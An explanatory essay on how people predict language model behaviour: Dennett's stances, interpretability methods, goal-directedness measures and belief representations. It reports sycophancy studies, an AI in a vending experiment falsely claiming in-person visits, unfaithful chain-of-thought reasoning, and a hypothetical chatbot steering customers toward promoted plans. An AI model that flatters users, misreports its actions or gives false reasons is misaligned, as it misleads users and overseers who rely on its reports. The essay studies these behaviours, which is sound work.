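# Predicting language models from mental states or from mechanisms

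## Three ways to predict what a language model will do

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and the people who use, test or regulate them often need to know how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tried. Some predict its behavior as they would a person's. They might reason that the model thinks the user is a nurse and wants to help, so it will tell the user the dose. Others start from how a company trained the model, or from what researchers have measured inside it.

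Philosophers disagree about how these kinds of account fit together. Some hold that correct predictions are enough to justify talk of a model's beliefs and goals. Others hold that such talk is true only if the model has the right sort of internal states, and still others expect a science of mechanisms to make such talk unnecessary. Much of the dispute depends on which kind of account better predicts new cases, and this can be tested.

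### The physical, design and intentional stances

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. In principle, she could take the *physical stance*, starting from the machine's actual physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of her own move through the hardware to the computer's reply. Nobody would do this for a real game. She could also take the *design stance*, which ignores what the machine is made of and relies on what its parts are for. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions to work out the reply, provided that nothing has broken. Most everyday prediction of machines works like this. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gave the example of an alarm clock, where anyone can tell from the dial when it will ring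 without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it.

The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for their own designers to predict in this way. What an opponent could still do was to ask which move would be best, and expect that one. This is the *intentional stance*: predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. *True Believers* sets out the procedure:

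1. Assume that the system is rational.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and its purpose. By default these are the relevant truths that its experience has put within reach. A false belief needs a special story about where it came from.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Derive what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that.

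We can predict without data from mazes that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese. Predictions like this tend to be coarse. Dennett conceded that we can't use this method to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though we may be very confident about which side he will take.

The stances also fail in different ways. A design-stance prediction goes wrong when a part breaks, and then only the physical stance helps. For example, knowing what an alarm clock is for doesn't help anyone predict what one full of liquid helium will do. An intentional-stance prediction goes wrong when the system is less rational than the predictor assumed. She can correct for this for a while by listing exceptions, for instance that this creature draws a certain inference about food but not about predators. As the exceptions pile up, the method becomes unworkable,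 and Dennett's rule is then to drop the assumption of rationality and predict from the design stance.

He thought that theorists should move in this direction anyway. Whoever calls some internal state a "signal" or a "message" takes out what he called a loan of intelligence, because something has to read the message. The theorist repays the loan by showing a mechanism that does the job without a little reader inside it. (None of this made mental talk a mere convenience for Dennett, who held that the patterns it picks out are really there.)

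### What goes on inside a language model

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The surrounding software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run passes through a stack of *layers*. A token enters as a generic list of numbers, a vector, and every layer revises that vector using information from the tokens before it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" comes to carry information about the class. The vector at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. How the layers revise activations depends on the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model.

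Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the training process in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in a body of text, often trillions of words long. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Developers then train it on example conversations. After that, people rank alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer they ranked higher.

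The objective used to train a model doesn't completely describe what the model does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from that objective that the model merely predicts tokens. This limits predictions from the design stance, because the training recipe leaves a lot open, and some of it can be learned only by examining the trained model.

### Tools for looking inside

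Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the internal parts responsible for a network's behaviour. Some of their tools can show only that an internal state correlates with a behaviour, while others can show that it helps produce the behaviour.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For example, when a sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are" because the subject is plural. A probe may be able to tell from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural, even for sentences that weren't in its training data. This shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so a probe alone provides only correlational evidence. (Researchers have also trained probes for truth, but they dispute what those probes detect.) To show causation, researchers have to intervene.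 Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects.

*Steering* interferes by addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a vector the researcher chooses, and α sets the strength of the push. A common way to get v is to average the activations over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average over examples that don't. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study that steers models away from agreeing with their users, compares its vectors with random ones at the same strength. This is a sensible check because a hard enough push in any direction may change the output. Steering is a limited causal test. It shows that pushing along v alters the behaviour, but not whether the model relies on v without the push.

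*Activation patching* gets closer to that. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, say "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", copies the activation at one place from the first run into the second, and checks whether the predicted verb changes from "is" to "are". If it does, something in that activation affects the verb. Unlike a steering vector, which a researcher builds, the copied activation is one the model computed itself.

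Patching tells a researcher where something happens more readily than what. For that the field looks for *features*: directions or units that respond to a recognisable property of the input or output. Single neurons often make poor features, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions by packing them in as nearly perpendicular directions that share neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them again. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long dictionary of directions:

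h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the directions, b is a constant, and for any one activation nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers label a feature according to the texts that activate it. The label is based only on correlation until someone turns the feature up or down and the model's output changes as one would expect from the label.

Researchers use *circuit tracing* to map a *circuit*, a connected set of features or components that together carry out a whole computation. Because the original network is hard to read, they build a *replacement model*, in which interpretable features replace some of the original components and approximate their outputs. They run it on a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. The result is a graph of the replacement model's steps from prompt to answer. The graph becomes causal evidence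 about the original model when researchers suppress or strengthen the same features there and see the change that the graph implies.

Accounts of this kind are closer to the design stance than to the physical stance. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes researchers splitting the network into simpler components and studying the role of each, rather than computing voltages on a chip. A breakdown into functional parts is what Dennett meant by a design, although here training produced the parts and people work out their functions afterwards. An ordinary design-stance prediction assumes that everything works as it should, whereas a circuit diagram shows what a part actually does, including its mistakes, so it can also predict errors. The loan of intelligence recurs in a new form, because anyone who labels a vector "deference" still has to explain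 how the rest of the network uses it.

### A wrong user and an agreeable model

Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks the model to confirm it. The model gives the correct answer, Canberra, when asked neutrally, but this time it agrees with the user. This tendency is called *sycophancy*, and we could have predicted it in at least three ways. From the intentional stance, the model wants the user's approval and believes that agreeing will win it. From the design stance, the people who ranked answers during training preferred answers that agreed with them, and training reinforced those answers. On a mechanistic account, activation space has a direction for agreement, and the user's wording moves the activation along it.

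All three fit the Sydney case equally well. They begin to separate when the circumstances change.

| New case | "It wants approval" | "Raters rewarded agreement" | "A direction drives agreement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an independent grader will see the answer | Less agreement | Probably as much as before, since the user's claim is still in the prompt | No forecast until someone measures the activation |
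| A reliable source backs a different wrong answer | Sides with the user | Probably sides with the user | No forecast until someone measures the activation |
| The user says something true while a researcher steers against agreement | Still agrees, since the claim is true anyway | No forecast | Less agreement |

The middle column includes "probably" because rewarded agreement could have produced either a habit that any user's claim triggers or one that depends on having a person to please, and the training history alone isn't enough to tell which.

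*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested the first two cases on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. In one condition the model learned that the user would see its answer, and in the other that only a private factual grader would. The false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both. The researchers also checked that the models understood who the audience was and could act on it when it mattered. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed whichever looked more trustworthy, and often favoured the source by a wide margin.

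That is evidence against "it wants approval", but less so against the intentional stance, because another attribution fits the same data well, namely that the model takes the user's claim as evidence and is too easily persuaded. If so, the audience shouldn't matter and a better source should influence the model more, and Shapira and colleagues found both. They also found that models adopt a source's answer more often as its stated record of accuracy improves. An unsupported claim does influence the models slightly more when it comes from the user than from a neutral third party, and approval or rater reward might still account for that difference.

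The third case, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026), used a much smaller and older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Buchan put both sides of 25 topics to it ("the Earth is flat", "the Earth is round") and built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. Steering with this vector made the model less willing to affirm that the Earth is round, so the effect wasn't limited to flattery. Describing the vector as a direction for agreement correctly predicts that agreement will fall, but not how much the fall will vary between topics. From similar starting points, agreement fell by 89 per cent on topics where the model would endorse both sides and by only 14 per cent on well-established facts.

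Not every model has a usable direction of this kind. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding none for giving in when a user pushes back on a correct answer. A mechanistic forecast can still beat the other two when it draws on the relevant parts of the model. Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, and the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Someone who knew about the shared weights could have predicted that side effect, which doesn't follow from the fact that raters rewarded agreement.

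### What makes a test of prediction fair

Each of these results is easy to explain after the fact. If the private grader made no difference, a defender of the approval account can say that the model wanted the grader's approval too, or suspected that the user would read the answer later. Dennett observed that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our idea of what the person knew or wanted, and only later doubt that the person is rational. He also reported the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's worry that mental explanations fit any data, like that of Molière's doctor, who says a powder causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue. Mechanistic explanations have the same problem. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so someone who searches them after a surprising answer has a good chance of finding a direction that distinguishes it from other answers.

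So whoever makes the prediction should first fix the beliefs and desires, the facts about training, or the direction, then write down what follows, and only then look at what the model does. The prediction also has to be specific enough to fail. In Dennett's view, astrology's apparent successes come from luck or vagueness, and "the model will try to be helpful" is about as vague as a horoscope. Predicting the model's exact wording would be too much to ask, but predicting which option it picks, or how often it changes its answer, is about specific enough.

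Predictions based on a language model's wants or its activations should be judged by how much accuracy they add to a simple forecast from its usual rate of behaviour. Dennett gave the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which one could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The resulting prediction that it won't move is always right, but the beliefs and desires add nothing because everyone already knows that lecterns stay put. In one set of trials by Shapira and colleagues, the model Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 per cent of the time, so a forecaster who always bet on adoption would have been right in 78 per cent of those trials without any theory.

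Buchan ran a small test that meets much of this standard. For each of his 25 topics, he took the lower of the model's two agreement rates, a behavioural score for how readily it endorses both sides, and fitted a line from that score to the effect of steering. He then measured the score on 12 new topics and forecast the effect for each before steering. Forecasts and results correlated at 0.84, with most forecasts within 10 to 15 per cent of the outcome. The worst miss was on the ethics of zoos, where he forecast an effect of 72 per cent and got 24. This respectable result suggests that the effect of an internal intervention can be predicted without internal measurements. A mechanistic forecast of the same effects would now have to be more accurate than one based on a score that anyone can compute by asking the model two questions.

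The 12 topics were new but covered the same categories as the first 25. A harder test uses *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ in kind from those used to fit the method or train the model. Replacing the audience with a private grader is a step toward such a test. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the field has lacked a systematic way to test whether attributing beliefs to a model lets an observer predict what it will do in new situations.

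## The case that predictive success is enough to justify mental terms

According to *interpretationism*, a system has a belief if attributing that belief predicts and explains what the system does. Dennett argued in *True Believers* that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in a wide range of cases. On his view, it has a particular belief if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief, and we can establish this without first examining its internal workings.

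This seems to make belief depend on the observer. A novice may find it helpful to think that a thermostat wants the room warmer, while an engineer can do without the idea. It would be odd if the thermostat had desires for one of them but not the other. Dennett answered that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. That answer needs an account of which features of the world make the stance work, and he gave one ten years later.

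### Patterns and compression

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed all six by repeating ten black dots and ten white ones along each row, which makes black bars, and adding random noise, more in some pictures than in others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A fairly clean picture can be sent in a much shorter message that gives the rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) and lists the exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88. In the noisiest picture, there are so many exceptions that listing them takes at least as many bits as the rule saves. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

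Dennett argued that a code has to be general, which rules out naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter. A code for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names that can take 900 bits, so it saves nothing. Mental explanations made up for one occasion fail in the same way. If a chatbot gives a bizarre answer and someone says that it wanted to give exactly that answer, they have named the event without giving a shorter description of it.

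Describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires can, when it works, be much shorter than describing its parts. Dennett illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick depending only on their present state and how many of their eight neighbours are on. Applying this rule gives every later state without error. In principle, patterns on the grid can form a general-purpose computer that plays chess. To predict its next move from the rule, we would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. From the intentional stance, we only have to look for its best move, which we could do in our heads, although the prediction could fail if the program plays badly or stray cells wreck the machine.

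The same data can also contain two real patterns. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a lot of errors. Brown has found a complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder for each bet. Both get rich. Brown can argue that his pattern is better, but not that Jones's is an illusion, because betting on an illusion wouldn't make money. Similarly, if Jones predicts a language model's behavior from its beliefs and Brown predicts it from its circuits, Brown's success doesn't refute Jones.

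### Why knowing the mechanism would not be enough

*True Believers* had already considered an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could predict everything we do from particle physics would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, just as an engineer doesn't need to attribute them to a thermostat. Dennett held that they would still miss a real regularity if they didn't see that different movements can have the same effect. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords, but countless other movements, by him or by another broker, would have affected the market in the same way.

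He then imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch a woman answer the phone. She asks whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

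Anyone who has a language model's weights is in something like the Martians' position. She can compute the model's next-token probabilities exactly by running it, but that doesn't give her a short description of what it does across many prompts. So interpretationists hold that no discovery about mechanism could by itself make talk of beliefs dispensable. Finding the circuit behind an answer explains how the pattern comes about. It would count against attributing a belief to the model only if it showed that predictions based on that belief would fail. For example, researchers might discover that a model answers chemistry questions from a memorised list and will get questions that aren't on it wrong.

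In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) uses a related argument against the claim that language models have no beliefs because they "just" predict tokens. He draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. We can describe how people sense temperature in all three ways, and all three descriptions can be true at once. If a complete lower-level description ruled out beliefs, humans wouldn't have beliefs either.

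Facts about training can still undercut particular attributions. Shevlin points out that people constantly write about their feelings, so a model that learned from their text would talk about feelings whether it had any or not. He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending business in its offices. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who relied on that stated intention to predict a delivery would have been wrong. An interpretationist can accept all this, because an interpretationist judges an attribution by how well it predicts what the system does, and a system's reports about itself may be poor predictors.

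The argument from patterns supports the truth of belief talk better than its usefulness, because a pattern can be real without being useful. If someone produced a circuit-level account that was as short as the belief-level one and more accurate, the beliefs would still be real by Dennett's criterion, but forecasters would have no reason to mention them.

### Measuring how much a goal helps

To find out how useful an attribution is, we need to score it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG. The researcher proposes a *utility function* U, which assigns a value to each outcome, and asks how well the system's choices fit those of a noisy pursuer of U. For a single decision, the pursuer takes action d in situation s with probability

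p_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here E[U | d, s] is the average utility that follows from taking d in s, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β sets how reliably the pursuer takes the better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. Of all the ways to reach a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. MEG is the pursuer's advantage over a uniform guess, at whichever β fits best:

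MEG_U = max over β of E[ ln p_β(d | s) − ln(1/k) ]

where k is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system really does. For a series of decisions, the terms add up, and the pursuer also takes later utility into account. Because the logarithms are natural, the unit is the *nat*.

Take a chatbot that recommends one of four phone plans to each customer, and assume that customers follow its advice. We propose that its goal is to get each customer onto the cheapest plan that meets their needs, so U is 1 for that plan and 0 for the other three. It recommends the cheapest suitable plan 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. The best-fitting pursuer has β = ln 17 ≈ 2.83, which gives exactly those probabilities, and so

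MEG = 0.85 ln 0.85 + 0.15 ln 0.05 + ln 4 ≈ −0.14 − 0.45 + 1.39 = 0.80 nats

A chatbot that recommended plans at random would score 0, and one that always recommended the plan that fit the goal would score ln 4, or about 1.39. A gain of 0.80 nats means that the goal makes a typical choice about 2.2 times as probable as random choice does. Over ten separate recommendations, the combined odds are roughly 3,000 to 1.

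MacDermott and colleagues prove some properties one would want from such a measure. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, since β halves to compensate, and a system scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Less intuitively, a chatbot that reliably recommended the worst plan would score as high as one that reliably recommended the best, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance on U, good or bad, is an accident.

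Random choice is a weak baseline, though. If the cheapest suitable plan is always the one called Basic, someone who knows only that the chatbot says "Basic" 85 per cent of the time will predict it equally well. Knowing the goal then adds nothing, as with Dennett's lectern. But if the cheapest suitable plan varies, so that the chatbot recommends each of the four equally often overall, knowing how often it recommends each plan doesn't help, and knowing the goal improves prediction by the full 0.80 nats.

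### Agents and devices

A tougher opponent would be a rule that describes what the system does without mentioning a goal at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up that contest. They describe a *device* by a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. Any system can be described in both ways, and if we start out indifferent between them, Bayes' rule gives

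P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over a family of candidate agents or devices. A family that could fit almost any behaviour gives the observed behaviour a low probability, because it spreads its probability over many behaviours that didn't happen.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each step a device took depended on its previous step and whatever lay directly ahead. Each agent headed for one balloon, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description scored 6.85 nats higher than the device description, a ratio of more than 900 to 1. The agent description also scored higher when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough,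 because the balloon was so hard to reach. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description scored about 19 nats higher.

A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device, though an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid them. That result is weaker than it looks because avoiding walls wasn't among the four candidate goals. The choice of candidates mattered even more on a path where the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The device description was ahead by almost 28 nats when the candidate agents had to stick to one goal, but the agent description was ahead by 34 nats on the same movements when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally.

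A system that reacts to its input without planning ahead can still be easier to describe as an agent, which is a useful lesson for language models. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays strongly even without searching through future moves. Describing the network as a device takes a vast list of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing it as an agent takes one line: "it wants to win".

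### When several goals fit

Different goals can earn the same score. Suppose that in every recorded conversation, the cheapest suitable phone plan was also the one that the company was promoting. "It wants to save customers money" and "it wants to sell the promoted plan" then both gain 0.80 nats. Now the company promotes a different plan, and the chatbot turns out to have been following the promotions all along. It recommends the new promoted plan 85 per cent of the time, and the cheapest only 5. A forecaster who had committed herself to the money-saving goal, with β as before, would score

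0.05 ln 0.85 + 0.95 ln 0.05 + ln 4 ≈ −1.47 nats

which is far worse than guessing. Recomputing MEG on the new choices would hide the failure, because the measure refits β afterwards and never falls below zero. A high score on old data is therefore no substitute for a forecast with the goal and β fixed in advance.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG applies only to the circumstances in which the behaviour occurred. They suggest that researchers might tell true goals from spurious ones by intervening and checking which goals still predict behaviour. One of their experiments shows how easily a spurious goal can arise. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal region while avoiding a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the region in steps. Because the best policy was to head for the region's nearest squares, the agent looked more strongly directed at those squares alone than at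 the larger region it had been optimised to reach.

They also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, its behaviour will look at least as strongly directed at that state as at the outcome. MEG therefore can't show whether the system wants the intermediate state for its own sake. For example, a chatbot that kept customers on the line because longer calls were its only way to sell them something could look as though it just liked long calls.

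Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed toward doing that, if we allow a complicated enough utility function. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would have little point. The researcher has to pick something beyond the text, such as the customer's bill, and if she picks the wrong thing she may miss a real goal.

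Dennett accepted that two interpretations of a person might predict about equally well, and that there would then be no fact about which was right. He thought this hardly mattered in practice for people, because a system with rich connections to the world leaves little room for rival interpretations. A thermostat's control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so only its wiring ties its states to temperature. If it also had eyes, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would be hard to think of anywhere else it would work. This reply is reasonable, but only to the extent that the observer has seen the system deal with varied circumstances. For the purpose of inferring goals, a language model observed on only one set of multiple-choice questions is closer to the plain thermostat.

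### Do language models behave as if they had goals?

Training after pretraining seems to make the intentional stance more useful. Shevlin notes that models fresh from pretraining tend to drift between voices and personalities, while the assistants that companies build from them keep a steadier character. One can predict much of what ChatGPT will say by assuming that it is trying to be helpful, honest and harmless. This assumption has some predictive success, but it is so broad that it rarely picks out one answer from several helpful ones.

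In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that the crucial question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation of them is that they promote goals. They find that models' behaviour in games suggests the rich planning that beliefs and desires require, but they judge the data inconclusive. They also discuss Cappelen and Dever, who argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument does not meet Dennett's standard, because a model could answer questions without its answers following a stable goal across situations.

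Games suit this purpose because their rules define success, so the researcher doesn't have to guess at U. But the model has usually been told to play, so playing to win may only show that it follows instructions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring the full goal-directedness of an agent that takes instructions requires including the instruction in the outcome under study. If researchers recorded only the results, a model that wins when told to win and loses when told to lose would look aimless.

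The sycophancy experiments by Shapira and colleagues come closer to what an interpretationist needs, because changing the audience distinguished between two attributions that fit the Sydney case equally well. The result supports a fairly specific claim about how the models treat what users tell them, which is much narrower than the claim that they have a general set of goals.

### Beliefs by degree

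Shevlin offers a middle option for people who are impressed by the predictive successes but wary of calling ChatGPT a believer in the full sense. He proposes that we treat language models as *minimal cognitive agents*, with limited beliefs, desires and intentions and perhaps little else in the way of a mind. He sets aside the question of whether they are conscious.

He bases this on a distinction between shallow and deep mental concepts. Nausea is deep, because our concept of it is tied to particular bodily processes. Mental imagery is deep too. Some people who report having no mental images can still judge whether two objects match when rotated, and we say they do this without imagery rather than with another kind of imagery. Belief is shallower, since we usually attribute it based on a steady pattern of behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against factory farms, we say she believes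 that eating meat is wrong, though we'd stop saying so if we learned that she was only trying to impress somebody. A model might therefore have beliefs even if its claims to be in pain are false.

On a rival middle position, models only play characters, and we can use mental terms for the characters as we do for people in novels. Shevlin thinks this leaves the predictive success unexplained. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own intention to seem angry explains the performance. If a model has no mental states at all, it's unclear what keeps the character consistent as the model takes in new information, searches the web and works with other systems. Training on human stories might explain some of this consistency, but he finds that explanation more convincing for the older, erratic models than for current assistants.

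One objection to attributing beliefs generously is that chess computers would then have them too. Shevlin responds by placing states along several dimensions, such as how they respond to evidence and how freely they combine with other states in reasoning, instead of classifying each one as a belief or not. Human beliefs also vary in these ways. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet they don't adjust their other beliefs to fit. A chess computer's states concern only chess, while a language model's cover almost any subject people write about. Shevlin allows that we may find nothing that human and machine beliefs have in common, or only that both support predictions.

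The graded view is also more useful to a forecaster than simply saying that the model believes something. Suppose a user tells a chatbot without long-term memory that a meeting has moved to Thursday. If we credit the chatbot with an ordinary human belief, we'd expect it to remember the change next week. But Shevlin observes that much of what models pick up from users lasts only as long as the conversation, so we should expect the chatbot to plan around Thursday only until the conversation ends.

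## The case that internal representations decide whether a model has beliefs

Suppose two chatbots give identical answers about European geography. One looks up each question in a list of prepared replies. The other stores facts about cities and borders and works out its answers from them. As long as every question is on the list, treating the chatbots as believers predicts both equally well, so interpretationists have no grounds for attributing beliefs to only one of them. According to *representationalism*, only the second chatbot could believe that Paris is in France, because having a belief means having an internal state with the right content and the right causal role.

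If that is correct, nobody can establish what a model believes just by talking to it. A researcher also has to find the state that represents Paris as being in France and show how the rest of the network uses it.

### From concepts to thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) described what this research would have to deliver as *propositional interpretability*, his term for explaining a system by its propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing, wanting or intending, each directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false.

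To identify a model's beliefs, researchers have to find which propositions it represents and whether it holds each one as a belief or a goal. Finding the active concepts doesn't show how they are combined. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even when the proposition is known, its role matters. A model that assesses loans might represent that banks often refuse a certain group of people. If this is a belief, the model knows something about banking, but if it is a goal, the model will discriminate.

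Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a challenge for the field. A thought logger would take in a network's activations and weights, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its attitudes. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with a *credence* (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A practical logger might therefore record only currently active attitudes, which a network would hold in its activations. Standing beliefs, like those a person keeps while asleep, would be in the weights.

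A logger needs some rule for deciding what a state represents. Chalmers sorts most philosophical proposals by whether they rely on information or use. On the information approach, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are around. On the use approach, it represents cats if it leads the system to do cat-related things, such as talking about cats or looking for them. He notes that few philosophers now expect either approach to be sufficient. The information approach works well for perception but less well for abstractions like democracy, and the use approach often leaves several interpretations open.

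None of the existing methods comes close to a thought log:

- Probes can read whole propositions, such as "there is a black tile on e4" in a board game. But each proposition needs its own probe, and training one requires knowing when the proposition is true. Feng and colleagues got further by training one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which go together, which lets them read off that Greg lives in Italy. This worked in a small invented world.
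- Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance. One that Templeton and colleagues trained on the model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million units, of which about 100 are active at a time. However, most of what it finds looks like concepts, and "Australia" and "hot" can both be active without the model representing that Australia is hot. Some features may not even be concepts. The one labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters someone, but people can flatter without thinking about flattery.
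- *Chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, is already in sentences and can mention goals and probabilities. Unfortunately, it often gives false reasons for the answer, as Turpin and colleagues found, and it probably leaves a lot out.

It is also hard to tell attitudes apart. Suppose a researcher decodes "the customer buys the insurance" from a sales chatbot. The chatbot might be predicting this, aiming for it, or supposing it for the sake of argument. Truth probes don't help much, because researchers train them on sentences they already know to be true or false. To train a similar probe for goals, they would have to know the model's goals in many cases, which is what they hoped to find out.

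The decoded state's effects may show whether it is a goal or a prediction. Chalmers thinks that any system with beliefs and desires must, roughly, act in ways it believes will bring about what it desires. So the researcher could strengthen the state and watch what the chatbot does. The chatbot should start persuading the customer if the state is a goal, but might start filling in the policy if it is a prediction.

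Chalmers is less demanding than many representationalists. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he allows "generalised" attitudes that even a thermostat could have, and he doesn't require that a network be built around beliefs and desires. He also grants that explanations of the algorithm will often give better predictions than explanations that mention attitudes. In his view, attitudes are still worth finding because people can understand them, and because they give reasons and reveal generalisations that a list of computations would leave out.

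### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, asked what a state must be like to count as a belief. They observed that the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on language models. Economists can give people a reason to report their true credences by paying them for accurate forecasts. A model can't collect the money, and it's unclear that it would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein added that models do little besides produce text, while researchers can inspect and edit every number inside them, so it makes sense to look for beliefs there.

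The first half of that argument is weaker now, because there is far more behaviour to study. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a job into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails. Being able to look inside the model is still an advantage.

The first condition is *accuracy*, which means that the state should usually be right about things the model ought to know. A direction that separates sentences about cities from sentences about food would fail, since it treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" alike. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that beliefs can be reasonable but false, and that developers could trick a model into false beliefs by training it on lies. They still require accuracy because it is hard to test whether a belief is reasonable, and because true beliefs would explain a model's success. They suggest that once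 a method reliably finds true beliefs, researchers can use it to look for false ones. False beliefs would especially interest a forecaster, because they lead a model to behave differently from what one would expect from the facts alone.

*Coherence* means that the state should be logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is rephrased. A state that marks both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true would fail. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model's credences in the two should add up to 1. However, properties other than truth, such as being what most Westerners believe, are coherent too.

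A state fails *uniformity* if it tracks truth only for comparisons between numbers and not for the locations of cities. This condition mainly benefits researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model with a separate way of tracking truth for each subject would have beliefs in some sense. But without a theory of where to look, researchers couldn't read the model's beliefs about a new subject or use them to predict anything.

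The last condition, *use*, requires the model to rely on the state when producing its output. Suppose a model's activations preserve a list of the moves in a board game. A probe that had learned the rules could work out the position from that list, even if the model never did. Editing the supposed representation of the board would then not change the model's moves to fit the new position. To test for use, a researcher could shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and ask the model what to take out in the rain. If its answer changes from an umbrella to a newspaper, that is some evidence that the state functioned as a belief.

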